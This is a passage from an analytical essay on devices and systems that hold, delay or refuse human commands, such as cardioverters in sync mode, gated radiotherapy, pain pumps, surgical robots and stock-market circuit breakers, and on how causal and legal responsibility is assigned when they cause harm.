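The choice of mode is especially difficult after a first shock. If the device leaves sync mode automatically, the next cardioversion may hit a T wave. If it stays in sync mode and the first shock has caused ventricular fibrillation, as it did for Buckley's patient, the device will withhold the second. *What Mistakes Can Be Made When Performing the Electrical Cardioversion Procedure?* analysed how emergency teams treated simulated patients at a competition. With each further shock, more teams forgot to turn sync mode on. The study suggests that devices might stay in sync mode, but recommends research on whether this would delay treatment of ventricular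 fibrillation. On the LIFEPAK, hospitals can set the default, and their choice affects which error is more likely.

A designer might instead have the device fire after, say, three seconds without an R wave. That would rescue a patient in ventricular fibrillation, but it could deliver a shock during the T wave of someone whose beats were too faint to detect. A loud alert that the device has found no heartbeat, with a button to fire at once, seems safer because the clinician can see the patient.

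The LIFEPAK also has an automated mode, in which software analyses the rhythm for about six to nine seconds and does not charge the device if it classifies the rhythm as one that a shock would not help. A clinician who disagrees has to switch to manual mode. Depending on the hospital's settings, she can do this directly, after confirming on the screen, or only with a passcode. A passcode keeps untrained staff from giving dangerous shocks, but forgetting it during a cardiac arrest could delay a shock the patient needs.

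### One command, many releases

Radiotherapy for a tumour in the lung or liver has to allow for breathing, which can move the tumour by a centimetre or more. In breathing-gated treatment, which hospitals have used for many years, staff start the session from outside the room, and a camera or other sensor tracks the patient's chest. The beam runs only while the breathing signal is inside a chosen window, often near the end of the out-breath, when the chest is fairly still.

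One press here leads to dozens of releases of the beam. If each breath takes four seconds and the window covers 30 per cent of it, the beam runs for 1.2 seconds per breath, and a treatment that needs 60 seconds of beam takes 50 breaths, or 200 seconds. A narrower window would spare more healthy tissue but lengthen the session, giving the patient more time to shift on the table. Like the crane's gate, this one relies on a proxy, in this case the movement of the chest. If the chest and the tumour stop moving in step, the beam can run at the right point in the breath and still miss part of the tumour.

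Pain pumps have a lockout between doses because an opioid takes several minutes to reach its full effect, and a patient in pain might otherwise press again before feeling the first dose. The cap on the total dose can make the pump refuse for much longer. Suppose each dose is 1 mg, the lockout is eight minutes and the cap is 20 mg in any four hours. A patient who presses at every opportunity gets the twentieth dose after 152 minutes and then has to wait another 88 minutes for the next one.

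The design's second safeguard is that a patient too drowsy to press the button receives no more of the drug. This fails if a relative presses for them, because the pump cannot detect who is pressing. Many pumps also record refused presses. A nurse who sees forty attempts and six doses has good reason to ask whether the settings are too strict, so the record can reveal a wrongful refusal in time to correct it.

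### What users can tell, and what letting go does

| Device | What the user can see, hear or feel | Does letting go cancel the command? |
|---|---|---|
| Knee saw with a virtual fixture | Resistance in the hand, and the planned cut on a screen | There is nothing to cancel, since the arm does not store a blocked push |
| Surgical console with an interlock | The instruments stop following her hands | There is nothing to cancel, since the system does not store blocked movements |
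| Cardioverter in sync mode | Markers on the detected heartbeats, and a message after the shock | Yes, until the device fires |
| Breathing-gated radiotherapy | The breathing trace and the state of the beam | Usually not, so staff have to stop the beam |
| Pain pump | On some models, a light when a dose is available | There is nothing to cancel, since the pump does not store a refused press |

The knee saw probably gives the clearest signal. The surgeon feels the refusal in the hand that gave the command, and *Robotic total knee arthroplasty for moderate to high-grade valgus knee deformity* describes a system whose screen also turns from green to red if she cuts too deep. The cardioverter is much less clear when it detects no heartbeat, because its main signal is the absence of markers, which a frightened team can easily overlook.

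Because the clinician has to hold the button, the cardioverter cannot act on a command that the clinician has dropped. The same requirement can also prevent a shock the clinician wants. In ordinary defibrillation a quick press is enough, so someone used to that may let go before the next R wave and get no shock. Stryker lists this as one reason a device may fail to deliver energy. Such a design would have helped the crane operator who had no cancel button, but it protects only people who know about it.

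### Who answers for a wrongful refusal

In 2005 Roland Mracek had an operation for prostate cancer at a hospital in Pennsylvania. According to *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (E.D. Pa. 2009), his surgeon had told him that the team would use a da Vinci robot to minimise the risk of erectile dysfunction. Beglinger (2019) recounts that the robot began to display error messages partway through the operation. The team restarted it, and the surgeon worked briefly before the errors came back. A company representative could not get it working either, so the surgeon finished with hand-held keyhole instruments. Mracek was left with erectile dysfunction and severe groin pain.

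Mracek sued the hospital and the manufacturer, but not the surgeon. The hospital left the case through a voluntary dismissal, and the manufacturer won. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, Barry (2010) wrote for the appeals court that nothing in the record would let a jury infer that the malfunction had caused the injuries. The surgeon's report described the malfunction without discussing its cause, so the case never settled whether the robot stopped because of a real fault or a false alarm. Stopping may well have been the right response to a real fault, but a refusal caused by a false alarm would have been wrongful.

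Patients harmed by a machine's refusal typically face Mracek's difficulty. A patient harmed by a mistimed shock can point to the shock, but Mracek had to show that a working robot would have prevented his injury. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* warns that without compatible logs from all the systems involved, it may be practically impossible to reconstruct what caused an injury. The manufacturer and the hospital are much better placed than the patient to keep those logs.

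There are serious arguments for leaving the whole duty with the surgeon. She knows the patient, chose the device and is there when it stops. In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper for the American surgical society SAGES, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) write that in current practice the surgeon is clearly responsible for the decisions made during care. A single responsible person also has a strong reason to prepare for a failure, whereas people who share a duty may each expect someone else to act. And a refusal, unlike a shock at the wrong moment, often leaves time for another method, such as the one Mracek's surgeon had ready.

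But she can use that time only if she knows the device is refusing and has a way around it. *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery*, a systematic review, finds that the literature ties responsibility closely to meaningful control over the device. A surgeon cannot change the test that locks an arm, but she may have some choice about what happens next. A 2014 draft manual from Intuitive Surgical describes how a team can disable a faulty arm or control box on one da Vinci model and continue without it, though the team has this option only because the manufacturer provided it.

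Hospitals make many of the other decisions, including which devices to buy, which defaults to set and who gets training. Edelson and Abella conclude that user errors with defibrillators happen within wider problems of this kind, and the FDA working group found fewer errors in departments that used the devices often. They recommend standard equipment throughout a hospital and hands-on practice every three months for staff who rarely use it. A nurse who moves from a ward where defibrillators leave sync mode after each shock to one where they stay in it could make a fatal mistake by using the device the way she did on her old ward.

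Hashimoto and colleagues also accept that liability may extend beyond the surgeon to a developer that designed the system badly or gave no warning of its dangers, and to a hospital that was careless in introducing or supervising it. *Medical liability in paediatric robotic surgery* also includes the bedside assistant and nurses, since they help set up and supervise the robot. It seems fair to hold them liable for a task they were given, such as checking a cable, but not for a refusal by the robot that nobody at the bedside could have predicted or overridden.

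The argument for holding the surgeon responsible is strongest when it concerns her preparation. She should know how to turn a mode off, check what the screen shows and have another method ready. *At the cutting edge* adds that teams need agreed procedures for taking over from a failed robot. The argument is much weaker when it concerns the refusal itself. If a clinician holds the shock button during ventricular fibrillation and the device silently waits for an R wave, she may share the blame for not noticing the mode. The hospital should answer for the default it chose and the training it gave, and the manufacturer for a device that can withhold a life-saving shock without indicating why.

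## Who causes the outcome of a gated action

Before we blame a clinician, a hospital or a manufacturer for a death, we have to know whether they helped to cause it. Gating makes this harder to determine because the person and the gate act at different times, and the gate may contribute only by holding the action back.

### When a release does harm

The law's standard test is whether the harm would have happened but for a given act. If the crane operator had not pressed "lower", or the controller had not released the operator's command at second eight, the bricks would have stayed in the air and the worker would have been unhurt. The press and the release both pass the test, and neither counts for less because the other was also necessary. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, similarly counts both lightning and an arsonist's match as causes of a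 forest fire that would not have happened without both. However, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people assign more responsibility to the human in a human-AI team. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that they see the human as more of a cause when the human and the AI both intend harm.

The but-for test picks out causes one at a time and doesn't show how they fit together. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, describe a situation with variables and "structural equations". Each equation computes one variable from others, and it works in one direction only, like an assignment in a computer program. Pressing the button starts the winch, but turning the winch by hand does not press the button. The crane accident needs six variables:

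- P = 1 if the operator presses "lower"
- H = 1 if the controller holds commands while the load is swinging
- E = 1 if the expiry is longer than eight seconds
- W = 1 if the worker walks under the load at second five
- L = 0 if the bricks stay up, 1 if they come down at once, and 2 if they start down at second eight
- I = 1 if the bricks injure the worker

Two equations connect them:

L = 0 if P = 0, or if H = 1 and E = 0; L = 1 if P = 1 and H = 0; L = 2 if P = H = E = 1

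I = 1 if L = 2 and W = 1; otherwise I = 0

Changing one variable at a time gives the following results.

| Change | L | I |
|---|---|---|
| None (the accident) | 2 | 1 |
| The operator does not press | 0 | 0 |
| The controller has no swing rule | 1 | 0 |
| The site engineer sets a four-second expiry | 0 | 0 |
| The worker stays away | 2 | 0 |

The row for the expiry assumes that the operator would have looked at the ground again before pressing a second time. On that assumption, the press, the swing rule, the expiry and the worker's walk are all causes of the injury. The worker's walk is included because a person can help cause an injury without being to blame for it.

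The swing itself is missing from the list only because it is treated as background in the equations. In Halpern and Pearl's account, an event can be a cause only if the model includes it as a variable, and they think disputes about causation should therefore be about which model to choose. At an inquiry, the manufacturer would probably want to treat the swing rule as background, as a normal feature of any decent crane, while the operator's lawyer would want to include it as a variable.

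With the model, we can also distinguish causing an event from delaying it. In an example of Bennett's, heavy rain in April stops a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. The June fire would not have happened without the rain, but Bennett rejects the idea that delaying a fire counts as causing one. Halpern and Pearl answer that the rain did not cause the forest to burn, but did cause it to burn in June instead of May. Similarly, the swing rule did not cause the bricks to come down, since they would have come down anyway. It caused them to come down at second eight, when they injured a man, instead of immediately, when the ground below was empty. The rule is therefore a cause of the injury but not of the lowering.

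When delays from several sources add up, which of them count as causes depends on how long each one is and how much delay the injury requires. Halpern imagines two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river and kill the fish. If the fish die at 120 kilograms, both companies are causes. If they die at 80, only the larger polluter is a cause under Halpern's definition, although the law would typically treat both as causes. Now suppose that the controller holds a command for eight seconds and a sluggish winch adds four. If an injury requires a total delay of at least ten seconds, the hold and the winch both cause it. If six seconds would have been enough, only the hold causes it, and the winch's manufacturer avoids responsibility because the controller's delay was longer.

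### When a refusal does harm

A wrongful refusal harms by preventing an action. Suppose a clinician holds down the shock button for a patient in ventricular fibrillation, but the defibrillator is in sync mode, so it delivers no shock and the patient dies. The but-for test then requires asking whether a shock would have saved the patient, much as Mracek had to show what a working robot would have done. Since shocks sometimes fail, the answer may be only a probability.

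The clinician's command did not cause the patient's death, unless waiting for the shock kept her from trying something else. The patient would have died even if she had never pressed the button. But by leaving the device in sync mode, she may have caused it not to deliver the shock.

In Halpern and Pearl's model, an omission can be a cause just as an action can, though some people doubt that an absence can cause anything. They discuss a patient called Billy, who is still ill on Tuesday because his doctor forgot to treat him on Monday, and the model counts the doctor's omission as a cause. But if the hospital has 100 doctors, any of the other 99 could also have treated Billy, and adding variables for them would make their omissions causes too. Halpern and Pearl leave those variables out because treating Billy was not the other doctors' job.

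The defibrillator's failure to shock the patient is easier to single out as a cause than most omissions. Unlike a colleague down the corridor who also didn't shock the patient, the device was there to deliver the shock and had received a command to do so. It was also searching the trace for an R wave the whole time.

The but-for test fails when a refusal has more than one sufficient reason, as refusals often do. Suppose a patient presses the button of his pain pump three minutes after the dose that brought him up to the four-hour cap. The lockout and the cap each block another dose, so the pump would still have refused if only one of them had applied. Neither rule therefore passes the test, and the refusal seems to have no cause.

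Halpern and Pearl's definition avoids this by testing each rule in an imagined situation where the other is absent, which makes both rules causes. Halpern later tightened the definition so that something counts as a cause only if changing it would have changed the outcome while some or none of the other variables are held at their actual values. The lockout can no longer be tested by imagining a pump without a cap, so the lockout and the cap together are the cause, and each is only part of it. This answer seems more useful to someone who wants to fix the pump, because relaxing only one rule would not have got the patient his dose.

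The tighter definition also works when one refusal happens before another would have. Suppose that a crane's command to lower bricks expires at second four, and at second six the whole site pauses for high wind. A longer expiry would not have brought the bricks down, because the pause would have stopped the command. But the pause did not actually stop this command. If we hold that fact fixed, a longer expiry would have let the bricks down, so the expiry, not the wind, caused them to stay up. Halpern admits to knowing no convincing way to prove any such definition right, and tests each version on examples like these.

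### Preventing a prevention

In double prevention, one event stops something that would have prevented a harm. If a technician unplugs a sensor that would have detected a worker under a load of bricks, the bricks injure the worker because the technician kept the sensor from preventing the injury. Many releases have the same structure. On a hoist whose brake grips until power frees it, the release removes what was holding up the load, and gravity pulls the load down.

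The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes two concepts of causation: dependence, where the effect would not have happened without the cause, and production, where the cause helps to bring the effect about. Halpern and Pearl use a single concept. Whether a controller pushes a load down or releases it should make no difference to who is responsible for the timing, even though releasing a brake produces nothing on a strict reading of production. Pulling the trigger of an ordinary gun also works by freeing a spring that a catch was holding back, so a manufacturer would have a poor excuse if it argued that its controller merely stopped preventing the descent.

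An investigator also cannot establish who caused an outcome just by checking each link in a chain of prevention. Hall extends Billy's story so that one dose of his medicine is harmless and two are fatal. Monday's dose causes Tuesday's doctor to withhold a second one, and withholding it keeps Billy alive. Yet on Halpern and Pearl's definition, Monday's dose did not cause Billy to be alive, because without it he would have had only Tuesday's dose and lived. A pain pump repeats this pattern every few minutes. Each dose triggers a lockout that protects the patient, but it would be silly to credit the dose with protecting him.

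### One harmful command in a thousand

Suppose users give a gate 1,000 commands, 20 of which would do harm. The gate stops 95 per cent of the harmful commands and 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Released | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful commands | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Harmless commands | 970.2 | 9.8 | 980 |
| Total | 971.2 | 28.8 | 1,000 |

The gate works well, cutting the expected number of harms from twenty to one, but 9.8 of the 28.8 expected refusals, or 34 per cent, are mistaken because harmless commands are so much more common. If only two commands in a thousand were harmful, 84 per cent of refusals would be mistaken, even with the same error rates. A manufacturer who advertised every refusal as a prevented accident would greatly overstate how many accidents the gate prevented. Halpern describes a similar case, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody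 has poisoned. Under the tighter definition, the antidote does not cause the drinker to survive.

The table shows much less about who caused the one harm. The gate released a command that was already harmful when the user gave it. Refusing the command would have prevented the harm, but with no gate the harm would have happened anyway. Whether the gate caused the harm therefore depends on the comparison, and Halpern and Pearl allow for such contrasts. Releasing the command caused the harm compared with refusing it, but not compared with having no gate. The crane is different, because its hold turned a harmless command into a harmful one. The people who designed a gate have more to explain if it created a danger by waiting than if it only missed one.

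The rates also don't show whether the user knew that the command was harmful, or whether the gate had the information to stop it. The gate might have missed an obviously harmful command because of a bug, or it might have missed one that no sensor could have caught. But a designer who ships a gate with these rates knows in advance that about one command in a thousand will end in harm, and has to be able to defend that number.

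### A human share in bits

Causes of this kind do not come in amounts, but people dividing up responsibility often want amounts. Douer and Meyer's ResQu model measures the human share of responsibility by how unpredictable the outcome remains once all the machine's variables are known. The share is 0 if those variables fully determine the outcome and 1 if they give no information about it.

The model measures uncertainty by Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the probabilities of the possible outcomes. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. For an outcome Z:

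human share = H(Z given the machine's variables) / H(Z)

If a person gives a command half the time and a gate is open 90 per cent of the time, whatever the person does, the action happens 45 per cent of the time and the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), is 0.993 bits. One bit of uncertainty remains when the gate is open, because the outcome then depends on the person, and none remains when it is closed, because the action cannot happen. The average is 0.9 bits, so the human share is 0.9 / 0.993, or about 0.91. If the gate is open only 10 per cent of the time, the action happens 5 per cent of the time, H(Z) is 0.286 bits and the average remaining uncertainty is 0.1 bits. The human share is then about 0.35, so the person controls much less of the outcome despite behaving the same way.

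These figures fit Douer and Meyer's definition only if "open or closed" is the machine's sole variable. The definition covers everything the machine senses, infers and selects, and a real gate senses the command and selects whether to release it. Anyone who knows that the gate released a command already knows that the action happened, so no uncertainty remains and the human share is zero. The crane operator would then have no share in any lowering. The problem is that in Douer and Meyer's main example the machine advises and the human decides last, whereas a gate acts after the human. To use the model on a gate, one has to describe the gate as it was before the command arrived.

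The word "share" is also misleading because the shares can add up to more than 1, so a court could not use them to divide up damages. Reversing the roles in the formula gives a share of 0.24 to the gate that is open 90 per cent of the time. Together with the human's 0.91, that makes 1.14, because some of the uncertainty depends on the human and the gate jointly and the formula counts it for both.

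In the main example, a weapon classifies objects as targets or non-targets and a human decides whether to fire. Once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human to the difference, the human's share of responsibility falls below 20 per cent. The human still makes the final decision every time, but a rational person in that position mostly does what the machine recommends.

### Testing the model on students

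Real people may not be so rational. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 students play factory inspectors. The students judged whether an item was intact or defective from the height of a rectangle on a screen, with the help of an indicator that turned red for a suspected defect and green otherwise. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped. Half the students got an easy version and half a hard one, and everyone worked with a good indicator and a poor one, for 100 trials each. Students earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for letting a defective item through.

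| Student's task | Indicator | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Good | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were reasonable except when students had a hard task and a good indicator. Those students overrated their own judgement and would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. Here a higher human share was a sign of worse decisions, which is a problem for using the share as a measure of *meaningful* human control.

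In a second experiment, 30 more students all had the hard task and a good indicator. When the indicator was set to give errors the same weights as the students did, the predicted share was again 12 per cent and the measured share was 43 per cent. When it was set to flag far more items as defective, so that it missed almost none, the predicted share rose to 73 per cent and the measured share to 85 per cent. So even an accurate machine leaves people with more to decide if its designers weight errors differently from its users. The students' ratings of their contribution closely followed the measured shares. No student had to wait for a machine before carrying out a decision, so the experiments support the model for advice but do not test it for gating.

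### Average shares and a single accident

An average share cannot determine who is to blame for one event. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes an example from a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor reports that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. The sensor is right in 99.975 per cent of alerts, while the operator's memory of which containers are full is right about 90 per cent of the time. Flushing a full container costs about 5,000 shekels, and climbing up to check an empty one costs 750. The cheapest policy is always to believe the sensor, and an operator who follows it has a share of zero.

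In the researchers' scenario, the sensor is wrong, the operator flushes a full container, and the factory loses 2,000 litres of milk. Of the five people at the factory who judged the case, the control-room operator thought the operator in the scenario bore little responsibility, while the shift supervisor thought the operator was fully responsible. Douer and colleagues regard such blame as unjustified.

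That conclusion may be premature. In the scenario, the shift supervisor had filled that container half an hour earlier, and a full one lasts about four hours. A phone call would have shown that the alert was almost certainly false. The supervisor was busy elsewhere and the operator had good reason to trust the sensor, so perhaps nobody should have expected the call. But we can't settle that from a share of zero averaged over thousands of alerts.

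Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, accept the general point. One event gives no distribution from which to compute an entropy, so they offer two other measures. One is how much of the information behind the decision came from the human. It compares the best estimate from all the evidence with the estimates that the machine's evidence and the human's would each have given alone. The other is how reasonable the choice was, given what the person knew:

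reasonableness = e^(value of the chosen action − value of the best action)

In Douer and Meyer's worked example, a system flags a problem. The chance that the problem is real is 72 per cent on the system's evidence alone and 1 per cent on the person's own observation alone. Combining the two correctly gives 8 per cent, so the person supplied most of the information (79 per cent on the paper's measure), and dismissing the warning was the best choice, with a reasonableness of 1. The problem turns out to be real. This will happen in eight of every hundred such decisions, and the person did nothing wrong in any of them. The paper suggests a similar analysis for the bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion to a rogue trader in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own systems. Ignoring one warning looks much worse if most warnings are true than if most are false.

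This is a better basis for blame than an average, but the measure of reasonableness has two weaknesses. First, it depends on the unit of value. For a dairy operator who doubts an alert, going to check costs on average about 737 shekels more than flushing. Checking therefore scores as almost perfectly unreasonable if value is counted in shekels, but scores 0.48 if it is counted in thousands of shekels. Second, the measure takes the person's information as given, when the complaint is often that they should have found out more. The dairy operator gets the top score despite not phoning. The crane operator could get the top score for pressing after one look at the ground, even if one look was not enough for a command that might wait fifteen seconds.

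### Narrowing someone else's options

Another way to measure causal responsibility starts from the people affected. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, had traffic in mind, where nobody can simply not act, since standing still in a lane also affects others. They therefore compare what a driver did with a default move that everyone knows, and count how many safe moves each leaves to someone else:

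reduction = (safe moves left by the default − safe moves left by the actual move) / safe moves left by the default

In their example, two vehicles share a narrow lane on a grid, and the default is to stay put. If the vehicle on the left stays, the other has six safe moves. If it advances one square, the other has five, a reduction of 1/6, or 0.17. A reduction of 1 means the other has no safe moves left. A negative figure means the move was courteous and gave the other more safe moves.

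In the crane example, suppose the worker can stay where he is or step in any of four directions. While the load is hanging, all five moves are safe. Once it starts down, staying or stepping forward would leave him under it, so three safe moves remain and the reduction is 0.4. But the metric covers only a single instant. When the operator pressed the button, the worker was still several seconds away and all his options were still safe, so the metric assigns 0 to her and the whole 0.4 to the controller. That understates her responsibility. A version for gated actions would have to measure how a command at t0 narrows people's options at t1.

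The result also depends heavily on the default. In George and colleagues' example, the same advance of one square scores 0 if the norm is to keep moving. If the crane's default is to hold, the release narrows the worker's options. If the default is to lower any steady load, the controller only followed its default and also scores 0. Someone has to decide what a gate's default is before anyone can measure the gate's effect on the worker, and the manufacturer should not decide it alone.

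### Two reckless commands

Two crane operators on neighbouring sites are in a hurry, and each presses "lower" without looking. A worker is standing under each load. Each winch starts only when its load is still. On one site the load is already still, so the winch starts at once and the load injures the worker. On the other the load is swinging, and the command expires before it settles. Only the first operator causes an injury, although both were equally careless.

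Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made such cases famous in the 1970s as examples of moral luck. If people are to blame only for what they control, the two operators must be equally to blame, because neither controlled the swing. Yet almost everyone would treat them differently, and the operator who injured someone would probably judge herself more harshly too. One way to reconcile these reactions is to distinguish fault from the obligations that follow from it. The two operators are equally at fault, but only one has a worker to apologise to and an injury to account for. The law also distinguishes attempts from completed harms, and some courts have asked who had the last clear chance to prevent the damage.

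When a gate controls the timing of an action, the operator's luck partly depends on how people designed the gate. The swing rule saved the second worker by accident, since it has nothing to do with people on the ground. If a sensor designed to detect people had saved him instead, its designers would deserve the credit. The operator's press is equally careless in both cases.

It is harder to judge an operator who presses without looking *because* she knows about the sensor. If the sensor stops 95 per cent of dangerous commands, she exposes the worker to a twentieth of the risk he would face without it, so she seems less reckless than an operator who does the same with no sensor. But if everyone reasons this way and dangerous commands become twenty times as common, as many will get through as if there were no sensor.

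An employer who investigates only injuries would retrain the first operator and leave the second at the controls. The crane's record of lapsed and refused commands could reveal both operators, but not who had been careless, since a command can also lapse when the load takes too long to settle. Someone would still have to ask the second operator whether she had looked.

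## Trading and payment systems that hold, block or pause orders

Three controls can stop or delay an order to buy or sell shares before it becomes a trade. The trader's own firm checks the order before sending it, a price band can pause trading in one share, and a circuit breaker can pause the whole market. Banks also hold or block payments when they suspect fraud. The harm is usually financial, and for some payments the rules set in advance who bears the loss.

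### Checks before an order leaves the firm

The SEC, the American markets regulator, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or suitable limits on price or size. When the SEC adopted this rule in 2010, it also told brokers to stop orders that a customer has no right to place.

The rule sets no numerical limits, so each firm chooses its own. Firms commonly use two kinds. A hard block rejects the order, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block displays a warning, which the trader can dismiss. These limits either refuse an order or release it at once, and neither kind stores it for later.

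FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary by the body that supervises American brokers, lists firms that set no reasonable limits on order size. In Britain, a regulator's review found that it was sometimes unclear who was responsible for these controls, according to the law firm Linklaters. If nobody is responsible for a threshold, it is likely to stay unchanged after the reason for it has gone. The review dates from August 2025 and introduced no new rules, according to Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*.

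### A price band around one share

Under the "limit up-limit down" (LULD) Plan, American exchanges keep each share's trades within a set percentage above or below its average trade price over the previous five minutes. The percentage depends on the share's previous closing price and its tier. Tier 1 contains the larger companies and the more heavily traded funds, and Tier 2 contains nearly everything else.

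| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | The same |

The bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day for Tier 1 and for the cheaper Tier 2 shares.

For example, a Tier 1 share with an average price of $25 has a band from $23.75 to $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75, a 15-second countdown begins. Trading continues normally if buyers take all the offers at that price or the sellers withdraw them within that time. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five minutes.

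Several bodies share control of these trading pauses. A committee of the exchanges and FINRA runs the plan, the SEC approves changes to it, two data processors calculate the price bands, and the listing exchange declares the pause. The exchange holding a waiting order handles it under its own rules.

The scheme has different rules at night. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that several exchanges planned to start overnight trading, from 9 pm to 4 am, on 6 December 2026. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approves temporary price bands for those hours. The lower band starts 20 per cent below the closing price or the last price at 7:45 pm, whichever is lower, and the upper band starts 20 per cent above whichever is higher. For shares that closed at $1 or more, each band must start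 at least $3 from the price used to set it. Trading does not pause automatically when a share hits a band. The listing exchange may halt a share, but exchanges then reject new orders for it, and trading in it does not resume until after the night session ends. An investor in Singapore who places an order during such a halt has to place it again later, but will see the new price first.

### Circuit breakers for the whole market

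A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading for everyone when one shared condition is met, much as high wind would stop every crane on a site. The exchanges write the rules and the SEC approves them. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) gives three thresholds for the fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from the previous day's close. Before 3:25 pm, a fall of 7 or 13 per cent stops trading for at least 15 minutes. A fall of 20 per cent at any time closes the market for the day.

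Exchanges differ in how they treat waiting orders during a trading halt. For the shares it lists, NYSE cancels hidden orders, which cannot take part in the auction that restarts trading, and keeps the rest unless their owners cancel them. Nasdaq keeps orders on its books unless the customer cancels them, according to its *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Frequently Asked Questions*. Cboe's *U.S. Market Wide Circuit Breaker FAQ* (2025) describes the same default for most orders. Cboe also lets members arrange in advance for a halt to cancel all their waiting orders, which in effect sets an expiry that applies only in a crisis.

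The choice matters most for a "market order", which accepts whatever price is available. Suppose an investor tells her broker to sell 1,000 shares at market when the last price was $50, and the order reaches NYSE just after a halt begins. If the auction 15 minutes later sets a price of $46, she receives $46,000 instead of the roughly $50,000 she expected. She could have cancelled the order during the halt. She could also have set a minimum price of $49, and the shares would have stayed unsold. By setting a limit price, an investor writes her own release condition, which the crane operator had no way to do.

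### Whether pauses calm a market

A pause is meant to give people who are selling because prices are falling time to find out why. But a trader who expects the market to shut may sell sooner to get out first. If enough traders do this, their selling pushes prices towards the threshold that triggers the pause. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China introduced a stock market circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. It paused trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index fell by 5 per cent and closed the market for the day if the index fell by 7 per cent. The index crossed both thresholds that day and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the breaker that evening. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States, so anyone who wanted to sell after the pause had good reason to hurry. But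 Chinese shares kept falling that month after the breaker was suspended, so it can't have caused the whole decline.

In the United States on 24 August 2015, the trouble came from price bands on individual shares. The S&P 500 fell by about 5 per cent soon after the opening, too little to trip the market-wide breaker. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund normally trades close to the value of the shares it holds, because dealers buy the fund and sell the shares, or the reverse, when the two prices diverge. That is hard to do when the fund or some of its shares are paused, and many funds fell much further than their holdings. Each pause may have been reasonable for the share concerned, but together the pauses took away prices that dealers needed to value other securities.

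Market-wide circuit breakers worked better in March 2020. On 9 March the S&P 500 fell 7 per cent in less than five minutes of trading (Morris, 2020, *Wall Street circuit breakers*). This triggered the first market-wide halt since 1997, and another followed three days later (Kiplinger, *How Do Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work?*). There were two more that month, but the index did not reach the second threshold on any of the four days. A working group of exchanges and other firms studied the halts and concluded that they had calmed the market without doing harm.

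*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, presents a mathematical model of investors who trade to share risk and know that a circuit breaker may halt trading. In the model, the breaker lowers prices and makes them more volatile even before it trips, which raises the chance that it will trip. This result is theoretical, and the size of the effect in a real market depends on who is trading and how much they have borrowed.

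There is plenty of data on price bands and pauses for single shares, but little proof that they reduce harm. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 occasions in 2025 when a share reached its band and started the countdown. 10,763 pauses followed, equal to 11.1 per cent of that number. The committee sees no need to recalibrate the bands. In a letter about the overnight rules, the members of the LULD Plan say they believe the bands have reduced the harm from sudden price moves. But both bodies run the scheme, and a count of pauses cannot show how prices would have moved without them.

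The evidence on circuit breakers is likely to stay mixed, because nobody can run the same crash with and without one. A wide gap between thresholds and an orderly restart probably matter more than whether a market has a breaker.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The sale did not go as planned. The Financial Conduct Authority, which polices how firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees their financial soundness, later investigated it.

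The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the fullest account. A spreadsheet tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader used the order system directly and typed 58 million into the quantity box instead of the value box. The system treated this as 58 million units of an index, each worth more than $7,600, and created 349 sell orders worth $444 billion in total.

A missing price then hid the error. The trader checked the total in a field that multiplies quantity by price. The price feed had failed, so the system used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected to see. Other fields on the screen showed the true total, but the trader did not check them.

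At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The soft block on the basket's total value could not display that value because it lacked market data. The trader could either cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without scrolling down. The trader then clicked "OK" on a last box that displayed the amount still to be sold, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended.

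| Stage | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket that the trader created | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248bn |
| Sent on to the trading system | 291 | $196bn |
| Rejected there on arrival | 7 | $7bn |
| Passed to the selling algorithm | 284 | $189bn |
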